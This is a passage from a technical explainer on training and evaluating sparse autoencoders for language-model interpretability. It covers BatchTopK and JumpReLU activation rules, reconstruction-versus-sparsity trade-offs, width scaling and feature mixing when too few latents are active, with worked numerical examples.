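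Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, moved the limit from the token to the batch. For a batch of b tokens, the SAE pools all the pre-activations and keeps the b × k largest. Here is a batch of three tokens with k = 2, so six values survive:

| Token | Largest pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 2.5 | 5.0, 4.0 | 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 2.5 |
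| B | 3.5, 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 | 3.5, 1.0 | 3.5 |
| C | 2.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 2.8, 0.9 | 2.8 |

Both rules keep an average of two values per token, but BatchTopK keeps four for token A and one each for B and C. Real batches are much larger: Bussmann and colleagues used 4,096 tokens, so at k = 32 and a width of 12,288 the SAE keeps 131,072 values out of about 50 million. The loss is again the reconstruction error plus the auxiliary term for dead latents, and gradients flow only through the values the SAE keeps.

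The number of active latents varied from token to token in the trained SAEs. In one, it ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others, with a peak at the low end caused by the marker at the start of each text. The average can be a fraction because only the batch total has to be a whole number. For example, in *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained a toy SAE at an L0 of 1.8, which meant keeping 900 values per batch of 500.

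Pooling makes a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in its batch, which is undesirable after training. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest surviving value in each of several batches (2.5 in the example) and average these values to get a threshold θ. A latent is then active whenever its pre-activation exceeds θ, regardless of the rest of the batch. This is still current practice. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, trains with exact BatchTopK selection and then switches to a fixed threshold.

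All latents share the same threshold. Training can give a latent a stricter cutoff by lowering its offset, but that also lowers every value the latent outputs, a problem ReLU has too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see no reason why every latent should have the same threshold, and suspect that sharing one is partly why BatchTopK does worse than JumpReLU when L0 is high. Other rules drop the shared budget and choose a count for each input, for example from an estimate of the input's complexity.

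### JumpReLU

A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ and learns it during training:

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

A pre-activation of 2 with a threshold of 0.3 gives a value of 2, where ReLU with a lowered offset would give 1.7. In the version that Rajamanoharan and colleagues first published, the penalty is the count itself:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

In the one-variable example, keeping the latent at its full value a now adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds a², so keeping it gives a lower loss when a is above √λ. With λ = 0.04 the cutoff is 0.2, the same as for the L1 penalty with λ = 0.4, but features of strength 2 and 0.5 now keep their full values.

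Training the thresholds looks impossible at first, because a tiny change in θᵢ changes nothing on almost every token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed that gradient descent needs only the slope of the average loss over many tokens, and that slope is not zero. Raising θᵢ a little switches latent i off on the few tokens where uᵢ was just above the threshold. How many such tokens there are depends on how densely the pre-activations are packed at that point:

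slope of the average loss in θᵢ = (E[Iᵢ | uᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ)

Here pᵢ(θᵢ) is the probability density of latent i's pre-activation at the threshold, and Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ·(x − x̂) measures how much the reconstruction error would grow if the latent were turned off. Training lowers the threshold when this growth exceeds λ, so the latent fires more often, and raises it when the growth is less than λ. The threshold settles where one more activation reduces the squared error by exactly λ, the penalty per active latent.

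The one-variable example agrees with the formula. Just above the threshold, the reconstruction is perfect and I is 0. Just below it, the latent is off, so the reconstruction misses the whole feature and I is 2θ². The average of these two values is θ², and setting that equal to λ gives θ = √λ again.

In practice, a program has to estimate this slope from one batch at a time, which it does by treating the jump as a steep ramp of width ε centred on the threshold. Each token whose pre-activation falls inside the ramp contributes (Iᵢ − λ)/ε to the estimate, and the others contribute nothing. This kind of surrogate gradient is called a straight-through estimator. A narrow ramp makes the estimate noisy because it includes few tokens, while a wide one makes it biased because it includes tokens that are not near the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on ε = 0.001 for activations rescaled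 to a mean square of 1.

Under this scheme, the penalty changes only the thresholds. The reconstruction loss alone trains the templates and decoder directions, as in TopK.

The trainer is back to tuning λ, and the right value depends on the model. To match BatchTopK SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues needed these penalties:

| Target L0 | λ on GPT-2 small | λ on Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
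| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

Quadrupling L0 required cutting λ fivefold on GPT-2 small and twentyfold on Gemma. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe how to avoid this tuning by replacing the penalty with λ(‖z‖₀/T − 1)², where T is the desired L0. As printed, the formula applies to each token separately, so it also discourages the number of active features from varying between tokens.

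Penalizing the number of active latents rather than the size of their activations may affect which latents make up L0. A latent with a large value on half of all tokens incurs a large L1 penalty, but its count penalty is no larger than that of a weakly activating latent that fires equally often. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents firing on over 10% of tokens with JumpReLU and TopK than with Gated SAEs. These latents always made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 80 latents, but each one adds more than 0.1 to L0.

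#### The tanh variant

In January 2025 Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published a different recipe for JumpReLU SAEs. It keeps the learned thresholds and replaces the count with a smooth curve:

λ Σ tanh(c · zᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

The function tanh rises almost in proportion to its input near zero and levels off at 1. With c = 4 and decoder directions of length 1, a latent value of 0.1 adds 0.38λ to the loss, a value of 0.5 adds 0.96λ, and a value of 2 adds almost exactly λ, so for strongly active latents the sum is close to a count. The slope is about twelve times as steep at 0.1 as at 0.5 and practically zero at 2, so the penalty pushes faint activations towards zero and barely shrinks strong ones. Because the curve is smooth, its gradient also reaches the encoder, whereas the count penalty changes only the thresholds. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ prevents the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations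 and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Another loss term revives dead latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this recipe on synthetic data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths, which they credit to Anthropic's training method. If the same thing happened in language models, the trainer could find the right L0 by varying the penalty and looking for the plateau.

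However, the toy data make a plateau easy to get. The 50 features are at right angles to one another in 100 dimensions, so each has almost no effect on the other features' latents. If features have a strength of about 1 when present and interference stays below 0.1, any threshold between those values gives the same count. In the one-variable example with a count penalty, λ can therefore range from 0.01 to nearly 1 without changing L0. Language models have many more features than dimensions, and the gap between a faint feature and an absent one is much less clear. In the Gemma settings above, L0 moves steadily from 16 to 64, but those settings used the 2024 penalty, and three points could easily miss a plateau elsewhere.

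### Encoder error and the amortisation gap

The encoder may switch on more latents than are needed to reconstruct the input. Suppose a dictionary has three directions in a plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.8, 0.6), and the activation vector is x = d₃. The third latent alone is enough to reconstruct x. But if the encoder's templates equal the decoder directions, their matches with x are 0.8, 0.6 and 1, so a cutoff of 0.5 leaves all three latents on. The reconstruction is then (1.6, 1.2), which is twice x.

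An encoder of this kind evaluates each latent separately, so it cannot take into account that d₃ already explains the match with d₁. A step-by-step method would pick d₃, subtract it, and stop because nothing was left. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 fixes this case, but the first latent then misses every instance of its own feature weaker than 0.9. Unnecessary activations can raise the measured L0 when training uses a penalty; they cannot raise it under TopK, but they displace latents that should be active.

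Statisticians call a one-pass encoder amortised because it learns a mapping once, during training, and then needs little computation for each new input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes this encoder produces and the best codes available. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE encoder must have such a gap. The proof assumes N features, at most K of them active (K being 2 or more), compressed into M dimensions, with M smaller than N but large enough for an ideal method to recover the features. An SAE computes its N pre-activations from the same M numbers by a linear map, so they cannot vary independently, and applying a simple cutoff afterwards cannot undo that. The theorem covers every possible combination of up to K features, so an encoder may still do well on the combinations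 that are common in its training data.

Their experiments belong to the early history of the question. They used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 active, and compared four ways of producing the code:

- an ordinary SAE encoder;
- an encoder with several layers;
- classical sparse coding, which solves an optimisation problem for each input;
- an SAE's dictionary with per-input optimisation in place of its encoder.

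Separate tests with the true codes known, with the true dictionary known and with neither known made it possible to distinguish poor encoding from a poor dictionary. The more elaborate encoders recovered the codes substantially better with little extra computation. On GPT-2 activations, encoders with several layers gave more interpretable latents. The natural conclusion in 2024 was that SAEs needed better encoders.

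In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi, Klindt and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the dictionary. They trained SAEs on synthetic data and tested them on combinations of features that never occurred together in training. As an alternative to the encoder, they used FISTA, an algorithm that starts each input with an empty code and improves it over many small steps. They scored recovery from 0 to 1, where 1 means the codes match the true ones up to order and scale.

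With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations at every size tested, up to 10,000 features. A classifier trained on those codes was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, so the information was recoverable. In a setting with 100 features, 10 active and 47 dimensions, a classical method that learns its own dictionary with FISTA improved from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training samples, but more data did not close the gap for SAEs.

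The most informative test replaced a trained SAE's encoder with FISTA and kept its dictionary. Recovery hardly improved, because many of the learned directions were wrong and no encoder can compensate for that. At 5,000 features, the classical method's directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and its recovery was no better than that of the SAEs.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried real activations, whose true codes are unknown. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on the classical method's codes, 94.6% on TopK SAE codes and 95.6% on the raw activations. On Pythia-70M, the three accuracies differed by at most 0.2 points. These differences are modest and concern how much useful information the codes carry, not how many latents should be active.

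The two papers point to separate errors in L0. A better encoder could remove latents that fire unnecessarily, but if the dictionary's directions mix features, the number of active latents in even the sparsest code is not a count of the features present. FISTA does not provide a neutral reference count either, because it minimises an L1-penalised loss, which also requires choosing λ and shrinks activations.

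### The methods compared

| Method | Who or what controls L0 | Varies by token? | Cutoff varies by latent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 penalty with ReLU | Training, in response to the chosen λ | Yes | Yes, through each latent's offset |
| TopK | The trainer, by setting k | No, unless fewer than k pre-activations are positive | No, it is the k-th largest value on the token |
| BatchTopK | The trainer, by setting the average k; afterwards the fixed threshold and the text | Yes | No, one threshold for all |
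| JumpReLU, count penalty | Training, in response to λ or to a target L0 | Yes | Yes, learned |
| JumpReLU, tanh penalty | Training, in response to λ | Yes | Yes, learned |

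## The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction

With these methods, a trainer can reach almost any L0. Researchers therefore usually train several SAEs at different L0 values and plot reconstruction error against L0. The plot shows how much accuracy is lost at each level of sparsity, and researchers also use it to decide which of two SAE designs is better.

### Measures of fidelity

The simplest measure is the mean squared error, which is the reconstruction error averaged over tokens:

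MSE = E[‖x − x̂‖²]

Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which can differ between layers by orders of magnitude. Dividing by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation vector μ removes the scale:

FVU = E[‖x − x̂‖²] / E[‖x − μ‖²]

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is also known as normalised MSE. The fraction of variance explained is 1 − FVU, so an SAE with an FVU of 0.25 explains 75% of the variance. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses the relative error ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖, which is not squared. A relative error of 0.5 therefore leaves a quarter of the squared length unexplained, which is much better than an FVU of 0.5.

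The other kind of measure looks at the language model's predictions. The tester runs the model on some text, replaces the activation vector at one layer with x̂, and lets the later layers continue from there. The model's cross-entropy loss (CE) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The rise in this loss is the delta loss:

ΔCE = CE(x̂) − CE(x)

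Many papers convert it into a share, using as a baseline the loss after setting the whole vector to zero:

loss recovered = (CE(0) − CE(x̂)) / (CE(0) − CE(x))

The share of loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 12.0 with the activations zeroed and to 3.2 with the SAE spliced in. The SAE recovers 97.8% of the loss, but a rise of 0.2 is large for a language model. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents that recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula, yet GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They prefer the compute comparison because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers a large share of it.

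The share of loss recovered can also make a good SAE look bad. If zeroing one attention layer raises the loss only from 3.0 to 3.1, an SAE that raises it to 3.02 recovers just 80%, even though it raises the loss a tenth as much as the first SAE.

### Why the measures can disagree

MSE weights errors in all directions equally, but the later layers of the model may depend heavily on some directions and not at all on others. If 99% of the variance lies along a direction that hardly affects the output, an SAE can explain 99% of the variance and still lose everything the model needs to predict the next token.

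In real models, massive activations can put nearly all of the variance in one direction. An SAE that reconstructed only that direction in Qwen-2.5-7B would have a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.001, so Delisle and Tan exclude the first principal component when they report FVU.

The trade-off also depends on where the SAE is inserted. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) measured SAEs on the residual stream, on the outputs of attention layers and on the outputs of MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately). FVU was roughly the same at all three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. The paper suggests that this is because every later layer reads the residual stream, while a single attention or MLP layer adds only a small part of it, so even a large error in that part is small relative to the total.

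The measures also differed when they applied SAEs trained on a base model to its chat-tuned version. On the chat model's own responses, these SAEs raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but they compared less well on FVU. They suggest that tuning may add chat-specific features that account for variance but have little effect on next-token prediction. On the users' messages, splicing in a base-model SAE sometimes even lowered the loss, but this negative delta loss does not show that the SAE is faithful. Chat tuning does not train a model to predict what users write, so a reconstruction that loses some of the tuning can improve predictions of their messages.

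MSE and delta loss agree better when the SAEs being compared differ in fewer ways. Gao and colleagues found that delta loss follows a power law in MSE as width changes, for SAEs of one design at a fixed L0. The relation differs between designs, and their TopK SAEs had a lower delta loss than the alternatives at the same MSE.

### Why error falls as L0 rises

An SAE allowed to use 64 latents per token can copy the activations of one that uses 32 and set the other 32 close to zero. Raising the limit on L0 therefore cannot raise the lowest achievable error, although imperfect training can make the actual error rise.

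The gain per latent shrinks because a good encoder spends its first latents on the largest components. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of four features at right angles to one another, with strengths 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Its squared length is 16 + 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 21.25. With the right dictionary, the errors are:

| Active latents | Squared error | Share unexplained | Gain from the last latent |
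| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21.25 | 100% | |
| 1 | 5.25 | 24.7% | 16 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 5.9% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.2% | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0.25 |

Real dictionaries have overlapping directions, so the gains are not exactly the squared strengths, but the order is the same. In this example, the error reaches zero at the true number of features. Activations in language models also contain many weak components and possibly noise, so their error curves keep falling and have no obvious corner where an SAE has found everything.

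### How to read the plot

The usual plot has L0 on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis, so the ideal SAE would be in the bottom left corner. Some papers plot variance explained instead of error, which puts the ideal in the top left. Each point is normally a separately trained SAE with its own dictionary, and a line joins points with the same design and width.

A design whose curve lies below another's has a lower error at the same L0 and needs fewer active latents for the same error. One SAE Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. If two curves cross, neither design dominates, and the ranking depends on L0.

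A fair comparison of reconstruction error needs closely matched L0 values. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tuned existing SAEs with a new activation function and compared each one with its original version, keeping their L0 values within 2% of each other. On Gemma 2 2B, the error fell for all 18 ReLU SAEs and 27 of the 36 gated SAEs, and rose slightly for seven of the other nine.

The count on the horizontal axis must also include every latent the decoder uses. A design that carries latent values over from earlier tokens can activate 20 new latents per token while its decoder sums many more. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* tests such a design by keeping only the K largest values that each decoder uses. The persistent SAE lost little accuracy because most of its extra values were small leftovers from earlier tokens, while a rival design with a dense component lost much of its advantage.

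### Curves from language models

*Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models develop during pretraining, reports this trade-off for SAEs with 8,192 latents that reconstruct activations from Pythia-160M. As the sparsity penalty rose from 0.4 to 1.8, L0 fell from about 160 to about 23 and the variance explained fell from 75% to 53%, an average loss of about 8 percentage points each time L0 halved. At that rate, a 10% difference in L0 would change the variance explained by about one percentage point, and a 2% difference would change it by about 0.2 points.

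He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent comparison across layers in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on the chat-tuned versions of Alibaba's open Qwen3 language models. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they covered the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of every layer, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 and target L0s of 80 and 160. They publish the results as plots, without a table of values.

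Averaged over all layers, doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. The extra latents may be reconstructing components that hold little variance but that later layers use. Judged by variance explained alone, these latents would seem nearly worthless. With only two L0 values, the comparison cannot show where the trade-off curve bends.

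For the residual stream and MLP outputs, SAEs in the first two layers preserved most of the model's performance, those in layers 2 to 4 did markedly worse, and performance gradually recovered from layer 5 to the last layer, 27. An L0 of 80 therefore gives different fidelity at different depths of the same model. He and colleagues suggest that the early dip marks a stage where the model mixes features more strongly, but they did not test this.

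Their ranking of the three sites conflicts with the one from Gemma. In Qwen3, the attention SAEs preserved performance worst. He and colleagues think attention outputs are harder to replace because they carry relations between tokens. In Gemma, Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs did the most damage, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, again found the highest delta loss in the residual stream of the newer Gemma 3 models.

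A difference in measurement could also explain the conflict. He and colleagues describe their "delta LM loss" as how far the model's performance recovers, but give no formula. If it is the share of the loss recovered, attention SAEs could score low because removing one attention layer does little harm, as in the 80% example. The SAEs are also applied at slightly different points, the Gemma ones to the attention heads' output before a final linear map and the Qwen3 ones to the output after it.

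In both Gemma suites, reconstruction improves as L0 rises, as expected. Gemma Scope 2 covers target L0s from 10 to 150 and widths from about 16,000 to about a million. McDougall and colleagues report that increasing either L0 or width improved fidelity on the 1-billion-parameter model.

#### The text behind the curve

The whole curve can shift up or down depending on the text used to evaluate the SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on several parts of the Pile and found the lowest delta loss on formulaic mathematics problems and the highest on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They had trained the SAEs on mostly English text.

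Training data has a similar effect. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on text from a single domain and compared them with Gemma Scope. The specialised SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every L0. An SAE trained on all kinds of text spreads its latents over many subjects, so it has fewer useful directions for any one subject.

In Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error is close to zero on the first token or two and rises quickly over the next few, so an SAE will look more accurate when tested on very short passages than on long ones.

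### Width against L0

Making an SAE wider lowers its error even if L0 stays the same, because each token can draw its active latents from a larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues measured the two effects together in 2024. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped improving and fitted this formula, where m is the width:

FVU ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k · ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

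The first term falls as the SAE gets wider. The second does not depend on width at all. Putting numbers into the formula gives these values of FVU:

| k | 8,192 latents | 32,768 latents | 131,072 latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 256 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 512 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 64 lowers FVU by about 0.0014 per added latent (last column), while increasing it from 256 to 512 lowers FVU by about 0.00012 per added latent, roughly a twelfth as much.

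An SAE with 131,072 latents and a k of 64 has an FVU of 0.37. An SAE with 32,768 latents needs a k of about 180 to match it. A paper that compares a new wide SAE with an old narrow one at equal L0 may therefore be measuring only the effect of width. Width also helps more at higher k. Going from 8,192 to 131,072 latents cuts the error by 23% at k = 32 and by 33% at k = 512.

Gao and colleagues restrict the fit to values of k far below the number of dimensions, where reconstruction is not yet trivial. The fit also describes only one model family at a particular depth. Larger models in that family needed more latents to reach the same error at k = 32, so an SAE with an FVU of 0.4 on GPT-4 is not necessarily worse than one with an FVU of 0.3 on a small model.

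As width grows, the fitted error approaches the second term, which is about 0.20 at k = 32. Gao and colleagues suggest that this remaining error may reflect noise or some other structure that sparse sums of directions capture badly. With unlimited width, however, the actual error can reach zero even at k = 1, because an SAE with a latent for every possible direction could rebuild any vector with one active latent. They point out that such a dictionary would contain no information about the structure of the activations, since its latents would cover the whole space evenly.

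In practice, wide SAEs can move some way towards this extreme. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "triangle" as separate features. A narrow SAE needs two active latents for a blue triangle. A wider one can add a "blue triangle" latent and use only that, with no loss of accuracy. Lieberum and colleagues consider it plausible that the sparsity penalty encourages wide SAEs to use capacity for frequent combinations instead of features they have missed. Latents in a narrow SAE also tend to split into several specialised ones as width grows.

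Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs of different widths for the middle layers of Gemma 2 so that others could study the effect of width. The widths range from about 16,000 to 524,000, each twice the last, and the same penalty strengths were used at every width. L0 can change with width even when the penalty does not, so measuring the effect of width requires comparing the full curves at the same L0. In that comparison, the wider SAEs had lower delta loss.

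Wider SAEs were not always better in the Qwen3 suite. At the same target L0, the attention SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved performance less consistently across layers than those with 16,000. At layer 2, the wider SAEs also explained unusually little variance at both L0 values. In principle, a wider SAE can do at least as well as a narrower one, so training difficulties probably explain these results.

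Gao and colleagues themselves call comparing MSE across widths unfair, because each active latent carries more information when it is chosen from a larger dictionary. Identifying one latent out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, and one out of 131,072 takes 17. Scoring SAEs by total description length would include those bits, which the standard plot leaves out.

### What the plot assumes

Using the plot to choose an SAE assumes that, at equal L0, the SAE with the lower error has better latents. It also assumes that any sufficiently low L0 is acceptable, so that moving along the curve only trades reconstruction accuracy for sparsity.

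Reconstruction error and L0 were reasonable measures to start with, because they are easy to compute and a language model's true features are unknown. Accurate reconstruction also matters in itself, since an SAE that omits half of what a layer computes cannot support a complete explanation of that layer. But both Gemma Scope papers, which publish curves of this trade-off, state that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

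Toy networks make it possible to check the first assumption, and Bal did so on the network with 22 features in 8 dimensions. He counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. These are his results for L1 SAEs, averaged over three training runs:

| L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
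| 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

From the first row to the last, the error fell by 40% and the share of recovered features fell by almost half. The shares are imprecise because each setting had three runs, but lower error clearly did not bring better directions. The comparison between designs tests the assumption more directly. At L0s of about 9 to 13, TopK had roughly a tenth of the error of L1, yet recovery worsened along a similar curve for both as L0 rose. TopK looks much better on the standard plot, but its advantage in finding the true features is far smaller than the gap in error suggests. All of these SAEs had many more active latents than the network had active features, so the result covers only L0s well above the true number.

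By contrast, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that a dictionary with exactly the right directions can have a higher reconstruction error than one that mixes features. They also reject the second assumption. In their view, an SAE with the wrong L0 learns different directions, so the choice of L0 changes both what the latents mean and how many fire.

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) trained a single SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B to reconstruct well at every budget up to 128 active latents. Its reconstruction error was as low as or lower than that of SAEs trained separately for each budget, so good reconstruction at a low L0 does not require a dictionary trained specifically for that L0. The shared directions could still be wrong, because the only evidence for them in this comparison is reconstruction error, which the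 critics distrust.

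## What goes wrong when too few latents are active

If an input contains more features than an SAE has active latents, the reconstruction has to leave something out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the SAE then learns incorrect directions, rather than just skipping the weakest features. Each latent absorbs parts of features that are correlated with its own. They showed this on synthetic data, where the experimenter decides which features are present.

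### Toy models with a known answer

Each synthetic activation vector is a sum of orthogonal feature directions. The experimenter sets how often each feature occurs and which features tend to occur together. The true L0 is the average number of features present per input.

The smaller toy model has 5 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 5 × 0.4 = 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are not correlated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained an SAE at an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct directions so that a bad result could not be due to an unlucky starting point. Training moved the latents for features 1 to 4 towards feature 0, but not towards one another.

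When the correlation was −0.4 instead, the same four latents contained a negative amount of feature 0. Across correlations from −0.5 to 0.5, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation and grew with its size, with no mixing at zero correlation.

Mixing also grew as L0 fell. In this model, an L0 10% too low caused clear mixing, and below 1.7, which is 15% too low, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the features. The pattern remained when the features overlapped slightly, as they do in superposition, but an L0 of 1.8 then did so much damage that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 1.9 instead.

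JumpReLU training settled near the true L0 of 11 on the larger toy model. This model has 50 features with a random pattern of positive and negative correlations, and their base frequencies range from 34.5% down to 5%. Those frequencies add up to 9.9 rather than 11, so the procedure that correlates the features presumably makes them somewhat more frequent.

An SAE trained on this model with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some latents also mixed features, but many were correct.

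Negative mixing could be widespread in language models, because most specific topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Someone reading the texts that activate this latent would have no reason to suspect the negative component.

### Why training favours mixed directions

To find the cause, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with exactly the right directions for the 50-feature model and limited it to an L0 of 5. They compared it with the SAE trained at the same L0, using 100,000 synthetic inputs:

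| SAE at L0 = 5 | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Correct directions | 4.88 |
| Trained, with mixed directions | 2.73 |

An average input has 11 features present but only 5 latents active, so the correct SAE leaves out about 6 features, each of which adds about 0.8 to the error. The trained SAE has no more active latents, but its latents also include parts of the missing features, and its error is 44% lower.

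The trained SAE also had the lower error at other L0 values below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where its directions looked almost nothing like the true features. A training method that found the true features would therefore look worse than existing methods on a plot of error against L0, wherever L0 was below its true value.

#### The two-feature case

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove the effect for two features, with directions g₁ and g₂ at right angles. In their numerical example, both features have a strength of 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with feature 2 on another 40%, and the remaining 20% contain neither, so feature 2 never occurs alone. The true L0 is 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2, but the SAE may use only one latent per input. It has no biases, and each latent's encoder template equals its decoder direction.

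The second latent's direction is fixed at g₂. The first latent has the direction

αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, rescaled to length 1

so α = 1 is the pure direction for feature 1. With the pure direction, the SAE reconstructs feature 1 perfectly when it occurs alone. When both features occur, it misses one of them entirely, for a squared error of 1. The expected error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Mixing in some of g₂ makes the first kind of input worse and the second kind better:

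| α | Error, feature 1 alone | Error, both features | Expected error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 0.8 | 0.059 | 0.529 | 0.235 |
| 0.618 | 0.276 | 0.106 | 0.153 |
| 0.6 | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use α = 0.6 as their example of a mixed direction, and it is very close to the best possible value. When a single direction d of length 1 reconstructs every input, the expected error is

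E‖x‖² − dᵀMd, where M = E[xxᵀ]

M is the second-moment matrix. Its diagonal entries are the average squared strength of each feature, here 0.8 and 0.4, and its other two entries are the average product of the two strengths, here 0.4. The error is lowest when d is the top eigenvector of M, the direction that makes dᵀMd largest. That eigenvector is proportional to g₁ + 0.618g₂, so α ≈ 0.618 and the error is 0.153.

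The off-diagonal entry, 0.4, tilts the top eigenvector away from g₁. If the two features never occurred together, that entry would be zero and the top eigenvector would be g₁. When the budget allows only one latent for a group of features that occur together, the best direction for that latent is their main direction of joint activity, which is generally not the direction of any one feature.

Fixing the second latent at g₂ simplifies the algebra but rules out a better solution. If that latent could move to the direction g₁ + g₂, the SAE would reconstruct every input perfectly, using the first latent when feature 1 is active alone and the second when both features are active. The first latent would then represent only feature 1, but no latent would represent feature 2 on its own. Whether the second latent is fixed or free to move, the correct dictionary does not minimise the error.

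### Which way the mixing goes

A second theorem by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shows that, for any number of features, a correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training can move away from it. They start with a TopK SAE that has the correct directions, no biases and matching encoder and decoder, then tilt latent i slightly towards feature j, from gᵢ to gᵢ + εgⱼ (again rescaled to length 1).

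The tilt helps on inputs where latent i is active and feature j is present, but feature j's own latent did not make the top k. Call this event A. If the two features have strengths aᵢ and aⱼ, the error from missing feature j changes from aⱼ² to

(aⱼ − εaᵢ)² / (1 + ε²)

For small ε, that is a reduction of about 2εaᵢaⱼ. On all other inputs, the error changes only in proportion to ε², which is negligible for a small tilt. Therefore, at ε = 0,

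slope of the expected error in ε = −2 · P(A) · E[aᵢaⱼ | A]

The strengths are positive, so the slope is negative whenever event A can happen. Gradient descent then moves latent i towards feature j, even from a perfect starting point.

However, the formula does not match the toy experiments. Its slope is negative for every pair of features that ever triggers event A, regardless of correlation, so it predicts positive mixing even for independent and anti-correlated features. The five-feature SAEs showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say in a remark after the proof that the sign reverses for anti-correlated features, but the product of two positive strengths cannot be negative.

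A small example confirms the theorem for SAEs without biases. Suppose each of two features occurs alone on 30% of inputs and both occur on 20%. Each is then present on half of inputs, and independent features would occur together on 25%, so these two are slightly anti-correlated. With one active latent, the correct directions give an expected error of 0.2. Replacing g₂ with the direction g₁ + 2g₂ halves the error to 0.1, so mixing in a positive amount of g₁ helps even though the features are negatively correlated.

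#### The effect of the bias

The decoder bias is a likely explanation for the gap, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not offer it. The SAEs in their experiments learn this bias, but the theorem leaves it out. The bias adds a constant amount bⱼ of feature j to every reconstruction, so when feature j's latent is off, the error depends on aⱼ − bⱼ. This difference is positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent (aⱼ = 0).

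Training sets bⱼ to the average of aⱼ over the inputs where latent j is off. On those inputs, a small tilt of latent i towards feature j changes the error at the rate

−2 · E[zᵢ(aⱼ − bⱼ)] = −2 · Cov(zᵢ, aⱼ)

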